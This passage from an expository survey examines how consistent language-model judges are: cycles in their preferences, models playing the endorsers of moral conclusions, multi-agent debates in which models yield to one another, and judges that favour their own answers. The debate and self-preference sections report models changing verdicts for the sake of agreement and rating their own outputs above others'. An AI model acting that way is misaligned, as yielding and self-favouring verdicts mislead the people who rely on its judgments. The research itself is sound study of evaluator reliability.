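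Clustering, which sorts items into groups of similar ones, can make the same mistake even without any repair. Single linkage puts two items in the same group if a chain of close pairs connects them, so it would group all three parents together even though A and C reject each other's views. Complete linkage requires every pair in a group to be close, so it would put B with either A or C, and the distances give no reason to prefer one to the other. Overlapping groups are more accurate, with A and B in one and B and C in the other. The overlap matters to someone forming a coalition, because B might be a good mediator between A and C, but getting on with both of them doesn't make them accept each other.

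Some clustering programs also use the triangle inequality to skip comparisons whose results they can infer from others, a saving that endorsement doesn't allow.

### Noise from the judge

The examples so far assume that every verdict is accurate. In practice some are wrong, and wrong verdicts can look like non-transitivity. Suppose a judge compares x, y and z, whose true order is x, y, z, and gets each pair wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. A cycle appears if only the verdict on x and z is wrong, or if it is right and the other two are wrong. The probability of a cycle is therefore

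ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

An error rate of 5% produces cycles in 4.75% of triples. A judge who tosses a coin each time produces them in 25%.

Much of the evidence on noisy judges comes from language models that developers use to grade other models' answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judges compared pairs of answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Language models often favour an answer because of its position, so Xu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, ran each order twice and averaged the results.

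Xu and colleagues' simpler measure is the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models' answers are inconsistent. It counts slight and severe inconsistencies equally. The finer measure uses the strength of each preference. Suppose the judge favours answer a over c with odds of 4 to 1, and b over c with odds of 3 to 2. If each answer has a single quality score, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the odds for a over b should be 8 to 3, a probability of 0.73. Xu and colleagues use a statistical measure of divergence to calculate how far the judge's actual probability is from the predicted one for each of the three pairs, then average the results, with zero meaning perfect consistency.

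| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo: inconsistent | GPT-4-Turbo: divergence | GPT-3.5-Turbo: inconsistent | GPT-3.5-Turbo: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each well ahead of the next | 4.0% | 0.112 | 21.4% | 0.265 |
| First well ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 0.134 | 22.5% | 0.259 |
| First two close, third well behind | 4.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% | 0.263 |
| All three close | 8.5% | 0.143 | 20.9% | 0.263 |

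GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the models it compared were close in quality, where an ordinary noisy judge would also make most of its mistakes. GPT-3.5-Turbo was almost as inconsistent as a coin flip, whichever models it compared. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the answers changed at least one of its three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even when the order made no difference, so position doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effect of position but made their preferences more inconsistent. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they tested.

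In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) draw a judge's verdicts as a tournament graph. Each answer is a point, and an arrow runs from the loser of each comparison to the winner. If the verdict changes when the two answers swap places, arrows run both ways to show a tie. Yu and colleagues look for groups of at least three answers in which every answer can be reached from every other by following the arrows. They exclude groups in which every pair is tied. With Qwen2.5-Max as judge, 67.96% of answers belonged to such groups.

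This figure isn't comparable with Xu and colleagues' 8.5%, because it counts answers rather than inconsistent triples. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. Only 5 of the 35 triples (14%) are cyclic, but all seven answers belong to one cyclic group, so the graph method gives 100%. Ties also raise the figure. If a judge ties x with y and y with z but prefers x to z, the method counts all three as non-transitive, although Luce's coffee drinker does exactly this.

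Yu and colleagues also use the graph to clean training data. They rank the answers in each cyclic group by their number of wins and discard the verdicts that don't fit this ranking, which leaves about 80% of the data. Training judges on the cleaned data made them more consistent, reducing the share of answers in cyclic groups from 64.28% to 50.50%, but their agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6%.

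Both studies concern one judge's preferences between answers, where a cycle is a fault in the judge, and neither measures the endorsement of values. An endorsement matrix records the verdicts of several value systems, so a broken chain may describe them correctly. Discarding parent A's rejection of C because it doesn't fit the rest would be the same mistake as replacing it with the chain that has the smallest total distance.

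### Newer judges and moral choices

Later models are not always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers to questions, found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Consistency also depends heavily on the task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested simple economic choices and gave GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet perfect transitivity scores of 1.000, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

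A low average rate of cycles can hide high rates in particular cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic. Yet between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality it was judging. This is partly because eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8% produces almost one cycle for every two documents. In the worst case, 30.4% of Mistral Small's triples for one document were cyclic, which is more than random verdicts would be expected to produce. Reversing the smallest number of verdicts that would remove every cycle didn't reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones.

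*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject of value systems. The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. A set contained all 21 pairs of principles, and each model judged 12 sets, at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders. They read each model's probability of choosing either description directly from its output.

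In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the choice the model favored on every pair. Random choices would do this in about one set in 416, so the models' choices have structure, though it is usually weak. In only 8 sets did the model follow its ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

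This sensitivity to order can also make a judge look consistent. If an experimenter always lists loyalty before fairness and fairness before liberty, a judge that always picks the first description will seem to have a perfectly consistent ranking. Averaging can create the same impression. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking that matched none of their individual sets. The absence of cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences is therefore weak evidence that its individual judgments are consistent. Wasson and colleagues tested the models with reasoning switched off, so models that reason first may do better, although step-by-step reasoning didn't help Xu and colleagues' judges.

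Inconsistent choices can come from several consistent rankings. Imagine a judge that answers each question from one of three rankings, chosen at random: x, y, z; or y, z, x; or z, x, y. It will prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, each two times out of three. Condorcet described this paradox for voters in the eighteenth century. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that language models can also choose as if from several rankings. They tested seven models on tasks that included choosing which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. In nearly all cases, one ranking plus independent random errors couldn't explain the models'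 choices, even when the wording and order stayed the same. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better.

A mixture of rankings doesn't have to reflect a mixture of values. Chawla and colleagues found the same pattern when the models compared the populations of American cities. One of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings placed Denver third of 50 cities and another placed it 41st, which is plainly confusion. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a mixture of rankings could explain their models' moral choices, and it could in only 13 of 60 sets. Their test was harder to pass because the probabilities had to fit a mixture exactly, while Chawla and colleagues allowed some random answers and asked only which statistical model predicted better.

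Repeating the questions shows whether a judge contradicts itself in the same way each time. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that a judge could produce a ranking without cycles on every run but a different ranking each time, or could repeat the same cycle on every run. They asked three small models which homeless households should get housing first and which emergency patients were most urgent. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

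Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the lists grew, whereas in a standard model of random error it falls towards zero. This is weaker evidence against random error than it seems. They made the shorter lists by sampling items from the full one, so a random triple from a shorter list is also a random triple from the full list. The share should therefore stay the same for any judge.

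Random errors create cycles in preferences, but they partly hide violations of the triangle inequality in endorsement scores. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, whether the right answer is yes or no. A true distance d will then appear, on average, as ε + (1 − 2ε)d. If two steps in a chain each have a true distance of 0 and the direct distance is 1, a 10% error rate makes them appear as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The direct distance then exceeds the sum of the steps by 0.7 instead of 1. If the judge is right more often than not, these errors can't, on average, make distances that satisfy the inequality appear to violate it.

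With small samples, the inequality can still fail by chance. If each of the three distances is based on 100 independent verdicts, the standard error of the excess can be as large as 0.09, so an excess of 0.1 could easily be chance. An excess of 0.7 is too large to put down to chance. Acceptance may really fail to carry along the chain, or the judge's errors may be uneven, for example because it is more lenient towards some authors than others.

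## Language models as endorsers, and what their moral debates show

A language model can fill a row of an endorsement matrix in two ways. It can judge conclusions by its own values, in which case the row belongs to the model and its verdicts are data about those values. Or it can judge Anna's conclusions as someone else, such as Ben, would. The row then belongs to Ben, and the model's own values are a source of error. A researcher has to choose between these uses before writing the prompt.

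### What each job needs in the prompt

A prompt for a model's own judgment must include the conclusion, the author's reasons and the grade of acceptance, but it doesn't need to assign the model a character. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind. The prompt contains a scenario, the question "is this action acceptable?" and a request for an explanation of at most one paragraph. A second model then sorts the answer into one of five classes, from strong endorsement to strong rejection. For an endorsement score, a stated grade such as "permissible" should replace "acceptable", which is ambiguous.

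A model that plays Ben needs a description of his values detailed enough to settle new cases, including which value he puts first when two conflict. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 345 high-stakes dilemmas, each with eleven descriptions of a character's outlook. The models answered yes, no or ambiguous when asked whether the character would find an action acceptable. When the character saw both sides but put one first, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet were each right about 95% of the time. When the character valued both sides equally, so that "ambiguous" was correct, GPT-5 was right only 24% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet only 51%. If Ben is torn, a model playing him will therefore often give him a definite opinion, and his row will contain too few abstentions.

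Lee and colleagues also measured how much a model's own preferences interfere with playing a character. If a model sides with self-esteem over safety in 40% of dilemmas when it has no character to play, and in 10% when it plays someone who puts safety first, the character description has moved it three-quarters of the way to full compliance. Across ten models, descriptions worked less well when they went against the model's own preference, but the correlation was weak (−0.24). It was strong for the Qwen and Llama models and not statistically significant for the Mistral, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 models. Most descriptions also worked better when the question was about the character ("Would Ben accept this?") than when it put the model in the character's place ("You are Ben. Do you accept this?"), so the first form is safer.

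We can check how well a model role-plays by comparing its answers with those of real people surveyed on the same questions. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) asked 20 models how acceptable different behaviours are in different countries, and compared the answers with two international surveys. The average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world, so a model may play a Dutch person much better than a Nigerian one.

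### Why reasoning is only a stand-in for reflection

Endorsement requires reflection, and the closest thing to it in a language model is the reasoning the model produces before its verdict. Many developers let users switch this "thinking mode" on or off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios in both modes, three times each. With thinking on, the average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens (words or parts of words) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Thirty-three tokens is only a sentence or two, which is too short for the kind of reflection Rawls described.

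Thinking changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis in 9% to 19%. Real reflection could also change theories more often than verdicts, since a person may keep a judgment and revise the principle behind it. But repeating the same prompt in the same mode also changed the verdict in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the theory in 4 to 22, so much of the apparent effect of thinking may be chance.

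More reasoning is not always more open-minded either. Lee and colleagues found that the reasoning behind wrong answers more often settled on one side early and kept defending it.

A model also usually judges each conclusion in a separate conversation, so it doesn't see related cases together. When Ben notices that his view of his dog's operation conflicts with his view of the lamb, he can revise one of them and carry the revision into the next case. Putting related cases into one conversation would help the model do the same, although its earlier answers could then influence later ones.

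### A thousand disputes about blame

A debate between models gives each one another party's reasons, which private reasoning lacks. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, first posted in October 2025) staged debates between OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, in which the models judged on their own behalf.

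The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. From 3,272 posts written in early 2025, the researchers chose the 1,000 that divided commenters most. The possible verdicts were that the poster, the other party, both or neither was to blame, or that more information was needed. The researchers instructed the models to put the correct verdict first and not to switch merely to reach agreement.

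In simultaneous debate, two models gave their first verdicts without seeing each other's. If they agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. When debating GPT, Claude changed its first verdict in 28.2% of dilemmas, while GPT changed its own in 3.1%. When debating Gemini, GPT changed its first verdict in six of 1,000 dilemmas.

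These percentages understate how readily the yielding model changed its verdict, because it could do so only when the pair had first disagreed. Claude and GPT disagreed at first on 33.9% of dilemmas. The yielding model changed its verdict on 28.2% of all dilemmas, which is 83% of those on which the two had disagreed. The last column of the table gives this share for every pair.

| Pair | First verdicts differed | Changed verdict, share of all dilemmas | Changed verdict, share of disputes |
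|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | Claude 83%, GPT 9% |
| Gemini and GPT | 46.4% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT 0.6% | Gemini 89%, GPT 1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |

The two highest shares may be overestimates. An appendix to the paper lists the most common patterns in these disputes, and it shows that Gemini kept its first verdict to the end in at least 33% of its disputes with GPT, and Claude in at least 24%. Gemini would then have changed its verdict in at most 67% of them, and Claude in at most 76%. Even with these lower figures, the disputes with GPT remain extremely lopsided, while Claude and Gemini gave way to each other about equally often.

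If verdict changes measured endorsement, Claude and Gemini would endorse most of GPT's conclusions and GPT would endorse almost none of theirs.

### The reversal when models take turns

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran sequential debates, in which the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with 66% agreement when the two judged separately. GPT therefore agreed with Claude on about 24 of every 34 dilemmas on which they would otherwise have differed, or roughly 70%. In simultaneous debates, GPT had given way in 9% of disputes.

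When GPT went first and Claude second, only about 40% of debates ended in the first round, fewer than when neither saw the other's verdict. Reading GPT's verdict therefore seems to have moved Claude away from it. Gemini behaved like GPT, agreeing in the first round of about 90% of debates when it went second.

To separate the influences on each verdict, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model in which every possible verdict v gets a score:

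score(v) = θ + φ + α·own + γ₁·earlier + γ₂·current

Here θ is the model's general preference for verdict v, and φ is how strongly the particular dilemma favours v. The term "own" is 1 if the model gave v in the previous round and 0 otherwise. "Earlier" counts how often v came up in previous rounds, and "current" counts how many speakers have already given it in this round. The probability of each verdict is proportional to e raised to its score. The researchers call α *inertia*, the tendency to repeat oneself, and the two γs *conformity*, the tendency to follow others.

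The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of choosing the verdict double.

| What makes a verdict more likely | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave it in the previous round (inertia) | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Each time it came up in earlier rounds | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Each speaker who has given it in this round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

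Suppose GPT would otherwise choose "both are to blame" with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If one speaker has just given that verdict, the odds rise to 9.2 to 4, a probability of 70%. From the same starting point, Claude's probability would rise only to about 21%.

GPT had both the highest inertia and the highest conformity of the three language models. It rarely abandoned a verdict it had already given, but if it had not yet given one, it usually adopted the verdict it was shown. The exact size of these effects depends on the statistical model used. A version with extra terms fits the data better and gives lower inertia for all three, but GPT still ranks highest on both inertia and conformity within the round.

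Not all models conform this way. In further debates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as stubborn as GPT, but its odds of choosing a verdict were roughly halved if an earlier speaker in the same round had chosen it.

The reversal makes it hard to treat verdict changes as a distance between value systems. GPT's and Claude's values presumably stayed the same between the two kinds of debate, yet GPT seems to accept almost none of Claude's conclusions in one kind and to accept them readily in the other. A researcher who had run only one kind would have reported a large asymmetry and might have attributed it to the models' values.

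### Why a change of verdict is not yet endorsement

A model can abandon its own verdict without accepting its opponent's. One three-way debate concerned a man who refused to spend his savings on a trip to Disney World, though his girlfriend had called the trip a dealbreaker. Gemini blamed the girlfriend, while Claude and GPT blamed nobody. In the third round Gemini blamed both partners, a verdict that neither of the other models had given, and it adopted their verdict only in the fourth. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest rate of verdict changes in the study, at 45%, but it failed to reach agreement in 28–31% of dilemmas, compared with 8–15% for the larger Llama model.

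Some changes may also have nothing to do with the opponent. Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked each model to judge the same dilemmas alone, and compared the answers with its first verdicts in the simultaneous debates. GPT's verdicts matched in about 85–87% of dilemmas, Claude's in 71–78% and Gemini's in only 53–54%. Part of Gemini's inconsistency came from the different prompt, since it blamed both parties in about 25% of its solo verdicts and 6–7% of those in debates. Still, a model that often changes its answer between conversations would probably change some verdicts in a debate whatever the other side argued. The study lacks a control in which the model is given no opposing argument before the second round.

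The explanations the models gave with their verdicts offer some evidence of real persuasion. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The overlap between the two models' values rose by about 30–60% in disputes that ended in agreement, compared with 6–17% in those that didn't. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's appeals to personal liberty, and GPT most often adopted appeals to empathy.

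This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because models that reached agreement through debate shared no more values than agreeing models generally did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was between 0.42 and 0.45 at the end of resolved disputes, and between 0.42 and 0.48 across all rounds in which two models agreed. A model that has switched verdicts also has to explain the new one, and the obvious reasons for it will often be the ones its opponent has just given.

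All three models also changed their verdicts more often when the prompt gave agreement and correctness equal weight, and the share of debates between GPT and Gemini that ended without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3%. The models presumably made some of those extra changes for the sake of agreement, which is acceptance but not endorsement. Models may also yield simply because someone has stated a view, and this needs to be tested separately.

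All three models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran each debate experiment only once. They acknowledge that newer models, which reason before answering, have made these three outdated. No one seems to have replicated the experiments with newer models. The most similar study is *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which includes a staged discussion where one model decides a moral dilemma after three others state their positions.

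### Agreement as a symmetric measure

Many studies compare models by how often their verdicts match. Raw agreement can mislead if both models favour the same answer, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the share in which they would match if each assigned verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

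In the simultaneous debates, Claude and GPT gave the same first verdict in 66.1% of dilemmas. GPT blamed only the other party in 79% of all dilemmas and Claude did so in 56%, so they would agree on that verdict 44% of the time by chance. Chance agreement on the other verdicts adds about 3 points, for a total of 47.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.661 − 0.471) / (1 − 0.471), or 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.27 for Claude and Gemini and 0.15 for GPT and Gemini.

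Madur's comparison of thinking modes, from May 2026, reports a kappa of about 0.84 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with thinking on or off. Madur's scenarios include many textbook cases with a yes-or-no answer, while the Reddit dilemmas were chosen for being contested and allowed five verdicts. The agreement therefore doesn't show that newer models' values are closer together.

For all five models together, Madur used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for more than two judges. It was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on. With thinking off, the models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios, and alpha on those 21 was only 0.08. With thinking on, the average number of pairs of models that agreed on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10.

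Thinking may not have caused that rise. Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, so some of the disagreement was probably chance and would have shrunk on any second attempt. Agreement fell in the other 79 scenarios, which started with unanimous verdicts, as four of them gained a dissenter.

Like Kendall's tau, kappa is the same in both directions and measures likeness rather than acceptance. The kappa of 0.36 between Claude and GPT is compatible with Claude giving way to GPT, GPT giving way to Claude, or neither giving way.

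### The missing matrix

The direct test of whether models endorse one another unequally would be to have each model reflect on every other model's moral conclusions and accept or reject them, producing a full endorsement matrix. No such matrix seems to have been published, either for models or for people's reflective positions, so the evidence for unequal endorsement between models is indirect.

*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest substitute. Twenty models wrote advice on 100 interpersonal dilemmas, and each then judged all the others' answers against those of a reference model. Mixtral 8x7B scored Llama 3 70B's advice 0.22 above the group's overall score for it, while Llama scored Mixtral's 0.08 below. The preference was one-sided, but the scores reflected how well written or useful the advice was as well as what it recommended. Some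 judges were also harsh or generous towards nearly every model, and a researcher would have to correct for this before using the scores to compare the models' values.

Mohammadi and colleagues also came close, by having each of their 20 models assess the moral reasoning of the other 19. They published the average approval each model received, from 69% to 94%, but not the scores for individual pairs. The judges also assessed whether the reasoning was coherent and culturally sensitive, and a judge can find an argument coherent while rejecting its conclusion.

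Studies of persuasion do publish results for each ordered pair of models. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another and found that they gave way more easily on subjective questions than on factual ones. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), pairs that influenced each other equally were extremely rare. But some models changed their position a lot no matter which model was arguing, and others hardly moved for any. This suggests that models differ in how easily they give way, and is weak evidence of whose values they share.

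## Judges that favour their own conclusions

A language model that reviews its own moral conclusions should accept most of them, because it judges them by the same values it used to reach them. An endorsement score is partly meant to record this preference. The preference is bias only when something other than the conclusion and the reasons for it leads the model to endorse it. Essay grading is different, because a model that marks its own essay above an equally good one is biased.

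| Why the judge says yes more readily | Which conclusions benefit | Is it bias? |
|---|---|---|
| It holds the conclusion | Its own, and the same conclusion from anyone else | No |
| It likes the writing style | Its own, and any written in a similar way | Yes |
| It finds the wording familiar | Its own, and any others it finds easy to predict | Yes |
| It believes it is the author | Whatever it takes to be its own | Yes |

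A model's bias towards its own conclusions inflates its diagonal entry in the endorsement matrix, where it judges itself, and can also inflate its distances from other models. Suppose a model would, after unbiased reflection, endorse 0.8 of its own conclusions and 0.7 of another model's. If bias makes it accept half of its own conclusions that it would otherwise reject, its endorsement of itself rises to 0.9. If bias also makes it reject a tenth of the other model's conclusions that it would otherwise accept, its endorsement of that model falls to 0.63, and the distance grows from 0.3 to 0.37.

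If every judge added 0.07 to its distances from all the others, the direct route from A to C would grow by 0.07 and the detour through B by 0.14, so broken chains would be harder to detect. If only some judges did this, the matrix would show an asymmetry unrelated to values.

### Recognition and familiarity

Early research examined whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with those by other models and by people. All three favoured their own. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 at this task above 90%, and trained models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them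 more strongly.

That correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that a model may prefer its own text because it writes in the style it rates highly, as a person might imitate an admired author. Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The swap had no clear effect on the other set, or on Llama 2 with either set.

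In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed instead that familiarity explains the bias. They used dialogues in which people had already chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. Most of the models favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the model had written them. A model may therefore favour its own answers only because they are predictable to it. However, they could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

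GPT-4's figure may also overstate the bias. People preferred its answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 dialogues, so the remaining 278 probably include many close calls, where any judge would make more mistakes.

### Separating favouritism from uncertainty

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the measured bias comes from such mistakes. A model that has answered a question wrongly probably finds it hard, so it may vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and compared the judge's votes:

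Δs(x) = s(x, own, better) − s(x, other, better)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the worse of two answers to question x. The worse answer is the judge's own in the first term and the other model's in the second, while the better answer is the same in both. The average of Δs over all questions is the self-preference that uncertainty can't explain.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with probability 62.0%, 19.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with probability 35.5%, only 0.3 points higher than for other models'. Both models would have counted as biased under an older measure.

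Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, with this baseline on 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In the abstract, the 89.6% seems to refer to the results that remained significant, but the introduction and conclusion both describe it as the share due to uncertainty, and the individual results fit that reading.

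The reduction varied widely between judges. On a set of maths problems it averaged 98.8%, but seven of the 11 judges had reductions above 100%, meaning they preferred other models' wrong answers to their own. Their results offset those of judges such as Qwen2.5-72B, which still favoured itself by 20 points. The reduction also varied with the type of question. On questions about truthfulness it averaged only 67.6%, so about a third of the apparent bias remained. Moral conclusions are probably more like those questions than like maths.

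Some of the remaining preference may also reflect sincere belief. If the judge wrongly chose option B and the other model wrongly chose option C, the judge may prefer B because it thinks B is right. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only other models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. This version of the test is the most useful for values because it holds the conclusion constant and changes only the author.

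### Liking the style or agreeing with the content

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to remove style instead. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a short reason for each answer, then looked at cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. A third model replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms, which made the judges worse at recognising their own answers and better at choosing the right one. Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, rose from 26.8% to 33.5%. People who compared the original and altered answers found no difference in quality.

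Mahbub and Feng expected to reduce the bias further by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would read like the judge's own writing. Instead, self-preference increased, apparently because the judge chose the answer it agreed with once the two no longer differed in style. They conclude that eliminating self-preference would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct. That might be worth attempting in a reading test, but it would make a measurement of values useless, since those beliefs are what the researcher wants to learn about.

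Style can also push a judge towards a rival's view. When Mahbub and Feng attached the judge's own reasoning to the rival's answer, the three larger models became more inclined to choose that answer. If the endorser restates each conclusion in its own words before judging, it may therefore give every author a higher score.

### A test without prose

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, eliminated differences in writing style by using a task that required no writing. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed pool of 200 single sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. All ten then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made them. The selections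 differed enough between models that a simple program could identify the model behind one 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average rating than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for how severe each judge is and how good each model's selections are. The remaining self-preference was 0.181 points, and it fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On every quality, these two judges gave at least 81% of their ratings to two neighbouring scores. A judge that gives everything nearly the same mark will seem to favour its own selections if the other judges mark them down, so there was good reason to exclude both.

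When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the bias differ between them, they again found no significant average bias, but the bias varied between judges by roughly half a point. Each judge has its own row in an endorsement matrix, so individual rows can be biased even when the average is near zero.

Zero self-preference isn't necessarily the right result for values either. Each model had chosen its 20 ingredients as the most useful for a story, so it might be expected to rate them a little higher than other judges did. Perhaps it didn't because the models chose for usefulness and rated for something else. If a model rated its own moral conclusions no higher than other judges did, after correcting for its leniency, a researcher should suspect that it had reached them by one standard and judged them by another.

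### Differences between judges

Newer models that judged prose clearly favoured their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap was positive for every model, including GPT-5.6 Sol at 2.94 places and Qwen 3.8 27B at 0.32.

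Measuring favouritism by the share of comparisons a judge awards to itself would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 put its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals', but the other judges also rated them best, and its gap was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B put its own answers above only 18.8% of its rivals', but still rated them higher than the other judges did.

Raw scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges gave them, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. Its scores alone would suggest that it underrates its own answers. Endorsement scores could mislead in the same way if a strict judge rejected many of its own conclusions and even more of everyone else's.

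When several judges rate the same answer, its quality can't explain why their ratings differ, but their beliefs might. GPT-5.6 Sol may favour its own answers because they match its medical views. Doctors could in principle settle which judge was right, but Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed that check. With moral conclusions, the gap between ratings would mix conviction with bias, and no medical review could separate the two.

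Some judges are biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired answers that two other models had scored as equally good. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose an equally good answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. Subtracting the same correction from every diagonal entry would therefore make many entries less accurate.

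### Labels and identity

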